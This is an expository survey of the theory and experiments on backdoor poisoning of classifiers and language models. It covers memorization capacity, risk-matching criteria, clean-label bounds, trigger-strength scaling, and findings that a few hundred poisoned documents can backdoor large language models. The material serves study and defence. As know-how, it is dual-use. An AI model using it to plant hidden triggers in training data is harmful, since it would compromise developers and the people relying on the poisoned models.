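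As an example of a class with zero capacity, suppose the toy model's clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the correct label is still the sign of x₁. Any other line through the centre gives different labels from h* in two wedges of the disc. These wedges have positive area, so no other function in the class agrees with h* with probability 1. Manoj and Blum prove a similar result for linear classifiers on convex bodies of any dimension.

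An attacker who accepts a few errors on clean inputs can still succeed on this disc. Suppose the trigger turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.01x₁, 0.9), which preserves the sign of x₁. A model with weights (1, −0.012) labels every triggered input −1, because 0.01x₁ is at most 0.01 and 0.012 × 0.9 is 0.0108. It disagrees with h* on only about 0.4 per cent of the disc. If triggered examples make up 1 per cent of a large training set, ERM picks a line with roughly this tilt, since it makes fewer errors than the correct line. This model would easily pass a test like TrojAI's. Manoj and Blum's conditions exclude it because no line fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly. Zero capacity therefore rules out only Trojans that cause no loss of clean accuracy.

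Capacity can also be positive when clean data cover the whole input space. In Manoj and Blum's example, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model class consists of functions that change sign at most d times, and h* changes sign s times. Two spare sign changes can flip the label of one point, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. This relies on single points having probability zero. On a computer with finite precision, each point has a small positive probability, so the capacity would formally be zero.

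### Adversarial training and filtering

A learner with more information than ERM uses can sometimes detect the attack. Suppose a linear learner is given a margin γ that the clean data allow. Its model must score every example at least 1 in the correct direction, using a weight vector of length at most 1/γ, which is enough for clean data. If the trigger moves an input by at most γ, turning a score of −1 into +1 takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. No permitted model can then fit a training set with enough clean and poisoned examples, and the failure to fit signals that something is wrong.

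Adversarial training extends this idea to other models. Manoj and Blum define the robust loss as the share of examples (x, y) for which at least one trigger in F makes the model return something other than y. Poisoned examples make a low robust loss impossible, because a robust model must return −t on A(x) when x has the true label −t, but the poisoned data contain such inputs with the label t.

Manoj and Blum prove that a learner who minimises the robust loss on enough data either gets a robust classifier or finds a loss so high that the learner can reject the training set. The theorem assumes that the learner knows F, can find the minimum, and works with a class of robust losses that has finite VC dimension. Knowing F is a strong assumption, which Khaddaj and colleagues' defender could not make.

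Manoj and Blum tried the method on MNIST with a faint "X" in the top left corner as the trigger. The adversarial training covered changes of the same size to any pixel. These are their results for the target label 0:

| Share of poisoned data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust training loss, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
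|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0.13 | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 0.24 | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.27 | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 0.41 | 6% |

Adversarial training nearly removed the Trojan, and the other nine target labels gave similar results. The rise in robust loss from 0.09 to 0.13 is less useful as a sign of poisoning because it is small, the estimates can be off by about 0.02, and a learner who has only the poisoned data doesn't know that 0.09 is normal.

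Many defences try to delete the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum prove that this problem is nearly equivalent to robust learning. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned. If a filter keeps almost all the clean examples, and some function has a low robust loss on the set that remains, then minimising the robust loss on that set gives a classifier that is also robust on new data.

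Conversely, a method that learns a robust classifier even when a third of the data is poisoned can be turned into a filter for data with up to a sixth poisoned. The filter splits the data at random into halves, trains a classifier on each half, and deletes the examples in the other half that the classifier gets wrong. A robust classifier gives triggered inputs their true label, which contradicts their training label, so the filter deletes nearly all the poisoned examples and few clean ones. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed. It extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, and it doesn't by itself provide a filter or a robust learner.

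### From a possible model to a trained one

If a suitable function exists and there are enough poisoned examples, exact ERM very probably produces a model with the Trojan, because every function without training errors very probably contains it. But in practice people train neural networks with gradient descent instead, which may stop before the model has fitted the poisoned examples.

The VC bound also greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attack needs. A network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so for a network with a million weights, the theorem guarantees success only with millions of poisoned examples. The face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues needed about 50. Manoj and Blum note that VC arguments do not explain why neural networks do well on new data.

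The toy example shows how much training time can matter. If the trigger adds (0, a) and gradient descent minimises the squared loss in very small steps, the second weight approaches its final value ρa² times as fast as the first. The capacity is 1 for both a = 20 and a = 1. But with ρ at 0.1 per cent, the model takes about 2.5 times as long to learn the trigger as to learn the clean rule when a = 20, and about 1,000 times as long when a = 1. In the second case, a trainer who stops early gets a model without a working Trojan.

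A stronger trigger also needs a smaller change to the model. The best-fitting second weight is −2/a, which goes to zero as a grows. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses the same effect in a proof for linear classifiers on normally distributed data. As the trigger gets stronger, the weights approach the benign ones and the loss on poisoned examples goes to zero.

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study how a small network trains. They point out that earlier theory, including Manoj and Blum's, looked only at the hypothesis class. They model each picture as a set of patches, where one patch contains one of K equally common features that reveal the class and the others contain noise. The attacker puts the trigger in one of the noise patches and flips the label.

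If we ignore noise and assume the trigger is orthogonal to the features, the network learns the features in time proportional to K/((1 − ρ)‖u‖³) and the trigger in time proportional to 1/(ρ‖v‖³), where ‖u‖ is the strength of a feature and ‖v‖ is the strength of the trigger. For small ρ, the network learns the trigger first if (‖v‖/‖u‖)³ is much larger than 1/(ρK). With K = 10 features and 1 per cent poisoning (ρ = 0.01), 1/(ρK) is 10, so the trigger must be well over twice as strong as a feature.

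A weaker trigger can still work later in training. A poisoned picture retains a feature of its true class, so the network can fit the flipped label only if the trigger outweighs that feature. These calculations address the gap that Manoj and Blum left, but they assume a network with a fixed second layer and rely largely on approximations of early training.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) examines the optimum of training instead of the path to it, and gives a guarantee for an attack with a single poisoned example. Its assumptions include that the clean data are bounded and that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the size of the training set. Under these assumptions, a regression model without the Trojan has a non-zero gradient with high probability, so it cannot be an optimum. The attack needs far fewer poisoned examples than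 the VC bound, but training may still stop before it reaches an optimum.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate the optimum exactly for two small models. The clean inputs form two overlapping, normally distributed classes, and the attacker shifts a small share of one class by a trigger and flips its labels. To keep the same success rate with a hundredth of the poisoned data, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a model with one added quadratic term. The required strength scales as ρ^(−1/2) in the linear model and ρ^(−1/4) in the quadratic one, where ρ is the poisoning ratio. In both models, clean accuracy changes by order ρ², so the change shrinks faster than ρ.

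Clean data in this set-up vary in every direction, so the linear model has zero capacity for the same reason as on the disc, yet the attack still works. This does not contradict Manoj and Blum, because the classes overlap and every classifier makes some errors, but it suggests that zero capacity offers little protection when the data are noisy.

An attacker still benefits from directions that clean data rarely use. By Seddik and Seddik's formula, the required trigger strength is proportional to the spread of clean data along the trigger, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that low-variance directions suit the attacker. (Seddik and Seddik's own commentary says the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

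Their result for the quadratic model assumes that its extra term already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When they also trained the direction, its overlap with the trigger reached 0.6 to 0.95 of the maximum. They also tested both models on simulated data with the means and covariances of MNIST 3s and 8s. With 1 per cent of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on the quadratic model and 15 per cent on the linear one, with no visible change in clean accuracy.

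## Wang and colleagues: matching the clean model's risk

Manoj and Blum's conditions require labels without noise. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, drop this requirement and compare risks instead. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model does about as well on both clean and triggered inputs as a clean model does on clean inputs.

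### The two risks

There are two labels, 0 and 1, and the target label is 0. The ideal predictor π returns the probability π(x) that an input x has label 1 under the clean distribution D. The learner estimates π from n training examples and answers 1 wherever the estimate exceeds ½.

The trigger adds a fixed vector η to the input, so A(x) = x + η. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds η to it and labels it 0, whatever its class was. If D_A is the distribution of these altered examples, the learner's data come from the mixture

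D_ρ = (1 − ρ)·D + ρ·D_A.

Some of the altered examples originally had label 0. Manoj and Blum exclude such examples, and so does the usual attack success rate.

A trained model f gives each input an estimate f(x) between 0 and 1. Its risks on clean and triggered data are

R_clean(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), π(x)) ],

R_trig(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x + η), 0) ],

with x drawn from the clean inputs in both cases. The expectations also average over training sets. The loss ℓ compares the estimate with the true probability and not with the observed label, so the ideal predictor has a clean risk of zero however noisy the labels are.

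Let f_c be the model that the learner gets from n clean examples and f_p the model from n examples of the mixture. The attack is successful if

max{ R_clean(f_p), R_trig(f_p) } ≲ R_clean(f_c).

The sign ≲ means that, as n grows, the left side stays below some constant K times the right side. The definition uses two clean references, the ideal predictor π to determine what counts as an error and the trained clean model to determine how much error is acceptable.

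### How close the predictions must be

The criterion never compares f_p with f_c directly, but it does limit how far apart they can be. For the absolute loss, |f(x) − π(x)|, the triangle inequality gives

|f_p(x) − f_c(x)| ≤ |f_p(x) − π(x)| + |π(x) − f_c(x)|.

Averaging over clean inputs and training sets turns this into

E|f_p(x) − f_c(x)| ≤ R_clean(f_p) + R_clean(f_c) ≤ (K + 1)·R_clean(f_c)

for large n. If both risks are 0.01, the two models' estimates differ by at most 0.02 on average.

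This limit on disagreement does not get looser when the labels are noisy, unlike the earlier limit for two equally accurate models. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, so π(x) is always 0.1 or 0.9 and no model can exceed 90 per cent accuracy. The accuracy bound allows two models that reach 90 per cent to disagree on 20 per cent of inputs, but if their risks are close to zero, they must nearly agree.

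Close estimates can still produce different labels, for example if one model returns 0.49 and the other 0.51. When the labels differ, at least one model is on the wrong side of ½ and is therefore off by at least |π(x) − ½|. If π(x) always stays at least τ away from ½, the disagreement rate is at most

(R_clean(f_p) + R_clean(f_c))/τ.

In the example with 10 per cent noise, τ is 0.4, so if both risks are 0.01, the two models disagree on at most 5 per cent of inputs. If π(x) is near ½ for many inputs, the criterion does little to limit how often the models' labels differ.

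The same inequality bounds the average gap between two clean training runs by 2·R_clean(f_c). So if K is 1, the poisoned model has the same bound as a second clean run. The actual gaps may still differ, because two clean runs can share errors that the poisoned model doesn't make.

### What "of the order of" lets through

The constant K can be any number, so with K = 10 a poisoned model passes even if its risk is always ten times the clean model's. For example, if the clean model's risk is n^(−1/2), the clean and poisoned risks are 0.01 and 0.1 with 10,000 training examples, and 0.001 and 0.01 with a million.

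An attacker could bring the clean risk to about 10·n^(−1/2) by altering 99 per cent of the data. That leaves 0.01n clean examples, and if the learner uses them normally, its clean risk is about (0.01n)^(−1/2), which equals 10·n^(−1/2). The main theorems of Wang and colleagues allow any fixed poisoned fraction ρ between 0 and 1.

The criterion rules out no model if the clean model's risk doesn't go to zero. The risk might stay at 0.05, for instance, because the model class cannot represent π. The absolute loss is at most 1, so every model then passes with K = 20 or a little more, including a clean model that ignores the trigger.

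### The bounds

At any point x, the poisoned data may contain both clean and triggered inputs. Let q(x) be the probability that an input found at x carries the trigger. Triggered inputs always have label 0, so the best estimate a learner can make from the poisoned data is

π_ρ(x) = (1 − q(x))·π(x).

A true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.45 where clean and triggered inputs are equally common, so the predicted label changes. Where the two kinds of input do not overlap, π_ρ equals π on clean inputs and 0 on triggered ones, as the attacker wants.

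A poisoned model can thus go wrong in two ways: the learner may estimate π_ρ badly, or π_ρ may itself differ from what the attacker wants. The upper bounds have one term for each:

R_clean(f_p) ≤ R_mix/(1 − ρ) + C·(H/(1 − ρ))^α,

R_trig(f_p) ≤ R_mix/ρ + C·(H/ρ)^α.

R_mix is the risk of f_p on the poisoned mixture, measured against π_ρ. A share 1 − ρ of the mixture is clean inputs and a share ρ is triggered inputs. In the worst case all the loss falls on one of the two groups, so the first term is R_mix divided by that group's share. If R_mix is 0.001 and ρ is 1 per cent, the first term is about 0.001 for clean data and 0.1 for triggered data.

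H measures the overlap between clean and triggered data. It is the probability that an input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes this probability larger. If H is small, few inputs lie far enough from their class mean for the two to mix. C and α depend on the loss, and both are 1 for the absolute loss.

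The upper bounds also require the difference between the class means, m₁ − m₀, to have a component along the trigger of at most a quarter of the trigger's length. Otherwise the trigger could move inputs from class 0 into the middle of class 1, where their label 0 would contradict the clean data.

The lower bounds show that some overlap is harmful whatever the learner does:

R_clean(f_p) ≥ C₁·(ρG)^β − C₂·R_mix^(α/β),

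R_trig(f_p) ≥ C₁·((1 − ρ)G)^β − C₂·R_mix^(α/β).

G is the lowest density of class 1 within a fixed distance of the point m₁ − η. The trigger moves inputs from there to the centre of class 1, where clean examples with label 1 are common. As the learner collects more data, R_mix usually goes to zero and the term with G remains. (The exponent β comes from the loss, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on n.)

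More poison thus tends to raise the clean risk and lower the triggered risk. Wang and colleagues checked this on MNIST with a faint two-by-two square in the lower right corner:

| Poisoning ratio | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on triggered data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 91% | 100% |
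| 99% | 42% | 100% |

Clean accuracy barely changes until most of the data is poisoned. The last row shows the 99 per cent attack described above, and anyone who tested that model would reject it. An asymptotic criterion cannot exclude this attack, because it does not constrain the model at any particular n.

### Distance alone

A year earlier, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a related idea in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that, in an effective attack, adding the new data hardly changes the predictions on original points that are far from the new ones. They derived this from a theoretical study of kernel methods and supported it with image experiments on neural networks. The hypothesis concerns how much predictions change, which is closer to a disagreement rate than to a risk, and it does not quantify how effective a particular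 attack will be.

Kernel smoothing shows why distance helps. It estimates π(x) by averaging the training labels, with weights that fall with distance from x. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, an example at distance 3 gets about 1 per cent of the weight of an example at x itself, and one at distance 5 gets less than a hundred-thousandth. Triggered examples that far from a clean input therefore barely affect its estimate.

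Distance can have the opposite effect in a rigid model. Take a model with a single weight w that returns the score w·x, and clean inputs +1 and −1, each labelled with its own value. Least squares gives w = 1. If 1 per cent of the data is replaced by an example with label −1, w falls to 0.94 when the example is at x = 2 and to 0.16 when it is at x = 20. The scores on clean inputs keep the correct sign in both cases, but the more distant example changes them far more. So the hypothesis can't hold for every model, and a theory based on distance must also assume that the model is flexible enough.

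### What the assumptions do

Wang and colleagues account for flexibility by assuming that the learner's risk on the poisoned mixture shrinks as fast as a clean model's risk on clean data. This assumption fails if the model class is not flexible enough to learn a second rule. Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity measures that flexibility.

A learner that can only choose a threshold on a line shows this. Let the clean inputs be −1 with label 0 and +1 with label 1. A trigger that adds 3 produces the inputs 2 and 4, both with label 0. The clean and triggered inputs do not overlap, but the labels along the line are now 0, 1, 0, 0, so no threshold fits them. The clean model's risk can be zero while R_mix stays above some positive level no matter how much data the learner has.

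Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the clean and poisoned distributions often belong to the same broad class of functions. If π has no abrupt jumps (a Lipschitz function), common methods such as nearest neighbours have a squared-error risk of about n^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of input dimensions. But an MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and at that rate halving the risk would take about 10^118 times as much data, so two models can share the rate without either having learned anything. The argument is more convincing if x is a short list of features extracted by a network, which the theory allows.

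The poisoning ratio ρ must also stay fixed as n grows. If ρ shrinks towards zero, the factor 1/ρ in the bound on R_trig grows without limit, and equal rates no longer imply success. Wang and colleagues leave this case open and conjecture that the answer depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm.

A nearest-neighbour learner illustrates their conjecture. Suppose it averages the labels of the 100 training examples nearest to an input, and 10 of the 10,000 training examples are poisoned. Then at least 90 of any input's 100 neighbours are clean. In the toy example with two weights, most neighbours of a triggered input from class +1 are clean +1 examples, so the attack fails however large the trigger is. Experiments on language models have since examined attacks with very small poisoning ratios.

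A third assumption is that each class's density falls steadily with distance from the class mean in any direction. Without it, a longer trigger can be worse than a shorter one. Suppose class 1 consists of two tight clusters 10 units apart. A trigger of length 10 that points from one cluster to the other puts triggered inputs with label 0 on top of clean inputs with label 1, while a trigger of length 5 puts them in empty space. The upper bounds remain true here but are useless for both triggers, because every input lies 5 units from the class mean and H is 1. According to Wang and colleagues, the density only has to fall steadily at large distances, so a trigger much longer than the gap between the clusters is safe again.

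Finally, the loss must be Hölder continuous, meaning that changing either argument by a small amount d changes the loss by at most C·d^α. The proof uses this to bound how much the loss changes when π_ρ replaces the target π. A loss that counts wrong labels doesn't satisfy this condition, since a change in probability from 0.501 to 0.499 can turn a correct label into a wrong one. For the lower bounds, the loss must also be at least a constant times d^β when the estimate is off by d. Otherwise, a loss that ignored errors below 0.1, for example, could stay the same even when the predictions had changed.

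The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, meets these conditions only if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The target probability on triggered inputs is exactly 0, so strictly speaking, the bound on the triggered risk does not cover this loss.

### How large a trigger must be

For normally distributed classes, one can calculate the necessary size. Suppose both classes have the same covariance matrix, with σ as the smallest variance in any direction, and the attacker uses a trigger of length s in that direction. The deviation of an input from its class mean along the trigger is then normal with variance σ. The usual bound on normal tails gives

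H ≤ 2·exp(−s²/(32σ)).

The 32 comes from the quarter length: (s/4)²/(2σ) = s²/(32σ). If the clean model's risk is about n^(−γ), the overlap has to shrink at least as fast. Setting the bound equal to n^(−γ) and solving for s gives

s = √(32σ·(γ·ln n + ln 2)).

So the required trigger size grows like the square root of ln n. For σ = ½ and γ = ½, it is about 6.9 for 100 training examples, 9.2 for 10,000 and 11.0 for a million. A better-trained clean model has a lower risk to match, but the trigger only has to be slightly longer to match it.

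Wang and colleagues also prove that an attack in this direction fails if s² is below some smaller multiple of ln n. In their proof, the length that guarantees success is at least four times the length that guarantees failure, and the theorem does not cover lengths in between. Their proof shows that the direction of least variance minimises the bounds. They conclude that this direction is the best one for the attacker, though a different direction might minimise the risks themselves.

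On normally distributed data, a trigger of fixed length eventually fails the criterion as the number of examples grows, because the clean model's risk goes to zero while the overlap stays above zero. For s = 20 and σ = ½, the overlap bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With γ = ½, the learner would need more than 10²¹ examples before an overlap that small could matter. The criterion therefore accepts a poisoned model whose risk is always ten times the clean model's, but rejects one whose risk is higher by a fixed amount too small to measure in practice.

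The result is different if the clean data do not vary in some direction. H is then zero for a trigger in that direction, and a further theorem shows that a trigger of any size succeeds. In the toy example, x₂ is always 0 on clean inputs, so the trigger can add (0, 20) or (0, 0.000001). Manoj and Blum's linear classifiers also have spare capacity in this case. Wang and colleagues use this case to explain why triggers that people can't see work on images, since high-dimensional data often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

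However, "any size" holds only in the limit. A kernel smoother with a width of 0.1, trained on the toy data with ρ = 0.2 and the tiny trigger, cannot separate (+1, 0) from (+1, 0.000001). Of the training examples at x₁ = +1, 80 per cent are clean with label 1 (the toy example's +1) and 20 per cent are triggered with label 0, so the smoother returns about 0.8 for both inputs and the attack fails. The attack starts to work only when the learner has enough data to use a width of about a millionth.

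### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data in two dimensions. The class means were (−3, 0) for label 1 and (3, 0) for label 0, and the variances were 3 in the first direction and ½ in the second. They trained a kernel smoother on 100 examples with ρ = 0.2. The triggers had lengths 1, 3 and 5, each at five angles to m₁ − m₀, from 0 to 180 degrees. They repeated each setting 20 times with 1,000 test inputs.

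Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs depended strongly on the trigger's angle and was lowest at 90 degrees, the direction of least variance. The error on clean inputs was fairly stable but higher at small angles, where the trigger pushes class 0 towards class 1.

These trends agree with the theory, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The direction of least variance is also perpendicular to the line between the class means, so either fact could explain why 90 degrees worked best. The experiment used only one sample size, so it cannot show how the required length grows with n. It also measured the share of wrong labels, a loss the theorems exclude.

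The bounds are weak at this scale. The condition on the means requires a length of at least 24 at 0 degrees and about 17 at 45 degrees, so the upper bounds cover neither angle. At 90 degrees and length 3, H is about 0.29 and H/ρ is 1.4. With the absolute loss, the bound on the triggered risk is then above 1, the highest that risk can be. Yet a line halfway between clean and triggered inputs would put fewer than 2 per cent of either group on the wrong side, so the attack can work well at lengths much too short for the theorem to guarantee success.

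The risk criterion has another gap. Unlike Tang and colleagues' repaired definition, it doesn't require a clean model to resist the trigger. In the 180-degree case, a trigger of length 5 moves the centre of class 1 from −3 to +2, well into the region of class 0. The ideal clean classifier, which splits the plane at x₁ = 0, already labels about 88 per cent of the triggered class 1 inputs 0, so a Trojan adds little.

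For real images, Wang and colleagues added a small square to the lower right corner of 5 per cent of the training pictures and varied its brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They report these accuracies for a ResNet, a common type of image network:

| Pixel value | MNIST, clean | MNIST, triggered | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
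| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Brighter squares worked better, as the theory predicts, but the faintest ones are a problem for it. MNIST digits rarely extend into the corners of the image, so even a pixel value of 1 should be enough in the limit. At that brightness, however, the attack worked only 72 per cent of the time and clean accuracy was only 82 per cent.

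Overlap is unlikely to explain the loss of clean accuracy. A learner that could not detect the square would still do best by giving each digit its true label, because about 95 per cent of the data supports that label. The loss presumably comes from the training process, which the theory covers only through its assumption about rates. The results also do not include a clean network, so they do not show how the two risks compare with a clean model's.

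Wang and colleagues also measured how much four published attacks on CIFAR-10 changed the data in each dimension, relative to the normal spread in that dimension. Three of them (WaNet, Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend) made their largest relative changes in dimensions with low variance. BadNets showed this pattern less strongly. This fits the idea that low-variance directions favour the attacker, though it is only a correlation across four attacks. WaNet also warps each image differently, while the theorems assume that the trigger adds the same vector to every input.

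The theorem about unused directions has a version for generative models, where the loss compares whole distributions of outputs. Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on MNIST with an extra class label, "10", that produced 7s with a small square. Clean data never contain this label, which makes it much like the second coordinate in the toy example. The mean squared error against the intended pictures was below 0.01 for both ordinary and triggered labels. In a translation model, a trigger word produced the attacker's chosen word more than 96 per cent of the time, and BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell by 0.3 per cent.

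### Poison with correct labels

Wang and colleagues prove all their main theorems for relabelled examples. They suggest that the same method would work for poison with correct labels, since one can again calculate the best estimate on the poisoned data, but they do not carry this out. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove bounds for that case in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, using a different method.

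In their set-up, the attacker picks a share α of the training examples in the target class, adds a trigger P(x) and leaves the labels alone. The trigger may vary with the input. (This α is not the Hölder exponent. If a tenth of the data belongs to the target class, α = 0.5 means a poisoning ratio of 5 per cent.)

Their first theorem limits the poisoned network's error on clean data. With high probability,

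clean error ≤ ((4 − 2α)/(1 − α))·(training error) + a term that shrinks like 1/√N,

where N is the size of the training set. The training error here is the share of the poisoned training set that the network gets wrong. For α = 0.1 the factor is about 4.2, so a training error of 1 per cent allows a clean error of 4.2 per cent plus the second term. The idea of the proof is that the unaltered examples include a random sample from the clean distribution, to which ordinary learning theory applies.

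The bound holds for every network of a given width and depth, however the learner trained it, so it is more specific than a risk averaged over training sets. But it doesn't involve a clean model, so "behaves normally" means a low error rate in absolute terms, as in the TrojAI test. The second term is also large for networks of realistic size. It contains mW²d²/N under a square root, where m is the number of classes, W the width and d the depth. For 10 classes, width 100 and depth 10, N must exceed ten million for that fraction to fall below 1.

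Triggered inputs are harder, because the poisoned training set contains no triggered examples from other classes. As with Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats, a network can fit the marked pictures without learning the mark. Yu and colleagues therefore add three conditions on the trigger:

- A network trained on clean data gives triggered pictures of the target class a low probability of their true label, at most ε on average.
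- The triggers on other classes resemble those on the target class. A factor λ measures the difference, and it is 1 if every picture gets the same trigger.
- The poisoned and clean networks differ by nearly the same amount in the target label's probability on the trigger alone as on the picture with the trigger. The average discrepancy is at most τ.

Under the first condition, the clean network's way of recognising the class no longer works on the marked pictures, so a network that fits them must have learned something else. Under the third condition, it has learned the trigger itself, and under the second, what it learned also applies to other classes. The resulting bound on the triggered error is small when ε and τ are near 0, λ is near 1, N is large and the training loss is small compared with α. A low training error rate isn't enough, because the bound uses the cross-entropy loss, which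 also depends on the network's confidence.

The third condition is the hardest to assess because it refers to the trained poisoned network. One can check it after training but can only assume it beforehand. Wang and colleagues also assume, in their equal-rates assumption, that the learner will pick up the attacker's rule, but their assumption is about the learner's performance on the whole mixture rather than one network's behaviour on the trigger.

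## Poisoned language models compared with clean ones

A classifier returns one label, which is either right or wrong, but most prompts to a language model have many acceptable answers. A language model also generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. A clean model given the same prompt twice will usually produce two different answers, so its disagreement rate with itself can be close to 1.

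Researchers therefore compare the probabilities behind the answers, or the predictability of the text, or scores on tests that do have right answers.

### Divergence per token

Suppose that after the same piece of text the clean model gives the next token v the probability p(v) and the poisoned model gives it q(v). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v)/q(v) ), summed over all tokens v.

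The KL divergence D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, their total variation distance is 0.1 and their divergence is about 0.02. Total variation distance is never more than √(D/2), so a small divergence guarantees that the two models assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token.

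*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses this measure to compare a model with its own state before tampering. The criterion averages the divergence over the positions in each of eight fixed prompts, and the largest of the eight averages must stay below 0.01. The paper also reports a mean divergence of 0.0566 between two copies of GPT-2, a small model, after the same fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) with different random seeds. A model retrained without tampering could therefore easily fail the test. The test makes sense only for an inspector who has the original model.

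A limit of 0.01 per token also allows large differences over a long answer, because small differences add up. Suppose the poisoned model copies the clean one, except that at every position it gives 0.9 per cent of its probability to a word that the clean model practically never uses. The divergence is −ln(0.991), or about 0.009, so the model passes. But an answer of 500 tokens contains that word with probability 1 − 0.991⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Swapping p and q would make this model fail, since D(q ‖ p) grows without bound as the clean model's probability for the word goes to zero.

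### Perplexity and test scores

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text with tokens v₁, …, v_T, it is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln q(v_i) ),

where q(v_i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 20.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measure closeness by the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, compared with a clean model that has the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule. They prove that if the loss is smooth and training reaches a well-defined optimum, the rise is generally proportional to the square of the poisoning ratio, much like the change in clean accuracy in Seddik and Seddik's models. Their own language models did not follow this square law, because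 the fitted exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They did not measure attack success.

Like accuracy, perplexity can be the same for two models that behave differently. If two words are equally likely to come next, a model that gives them 60 and 40 per cent has the same perplexity as one that gives them 40 and 60. Perplexity can also miss misbehaviour when the output is fluent. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger makes a model fluently agree with a user's wrong answer to a factual question. Such questions have right answers, so accuracy can be measured instead. The poisoned models still answered about 88 per cent of untriggered questions correctly.

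### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The team came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, and also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each setting was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

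The Trojan was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that a perplexity increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the data at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

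"Near-constant" is an approximation. Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240, while the larger ones reached 400 or more. Data and model size grew together in most of the comparison, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range.

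Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other Trojans. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They used poisoning ratios from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the same behaviour, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In their fitted formula for fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly like ln ln n, where n is the size of the dataset, though they warn that other formulas would fit too. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ln ln n grows by only about a quarter.

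### Ordinary behaviour and near misses

The gibberish experiments used the poisoned model's own output without the trigger as the reference. The perplexity of this untriggered output stayed low and flat throughout training, but low perplexity shows only that the text is fluent. All 72 models were trained on data containing poison, so there was no fully clean model to compare them with.

The German experiments included more checks. They measured clean accuracy, the share of untriggered continuations that stayed in the original language, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts with a phrase that resembled the trigger. The usual two conditions for a successful attack hardly constrain what a model does on near-trigger prompts, because these are rare in ordinary use and don't count as triggered inputs. This behavior matters in practice because a tester can find the attack much more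 easily if phrases similar to the trigger also set it off.

Clean accuracy did not change. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after training on batches of only poisoned samples, but it returned to almost 1 with further clean training.

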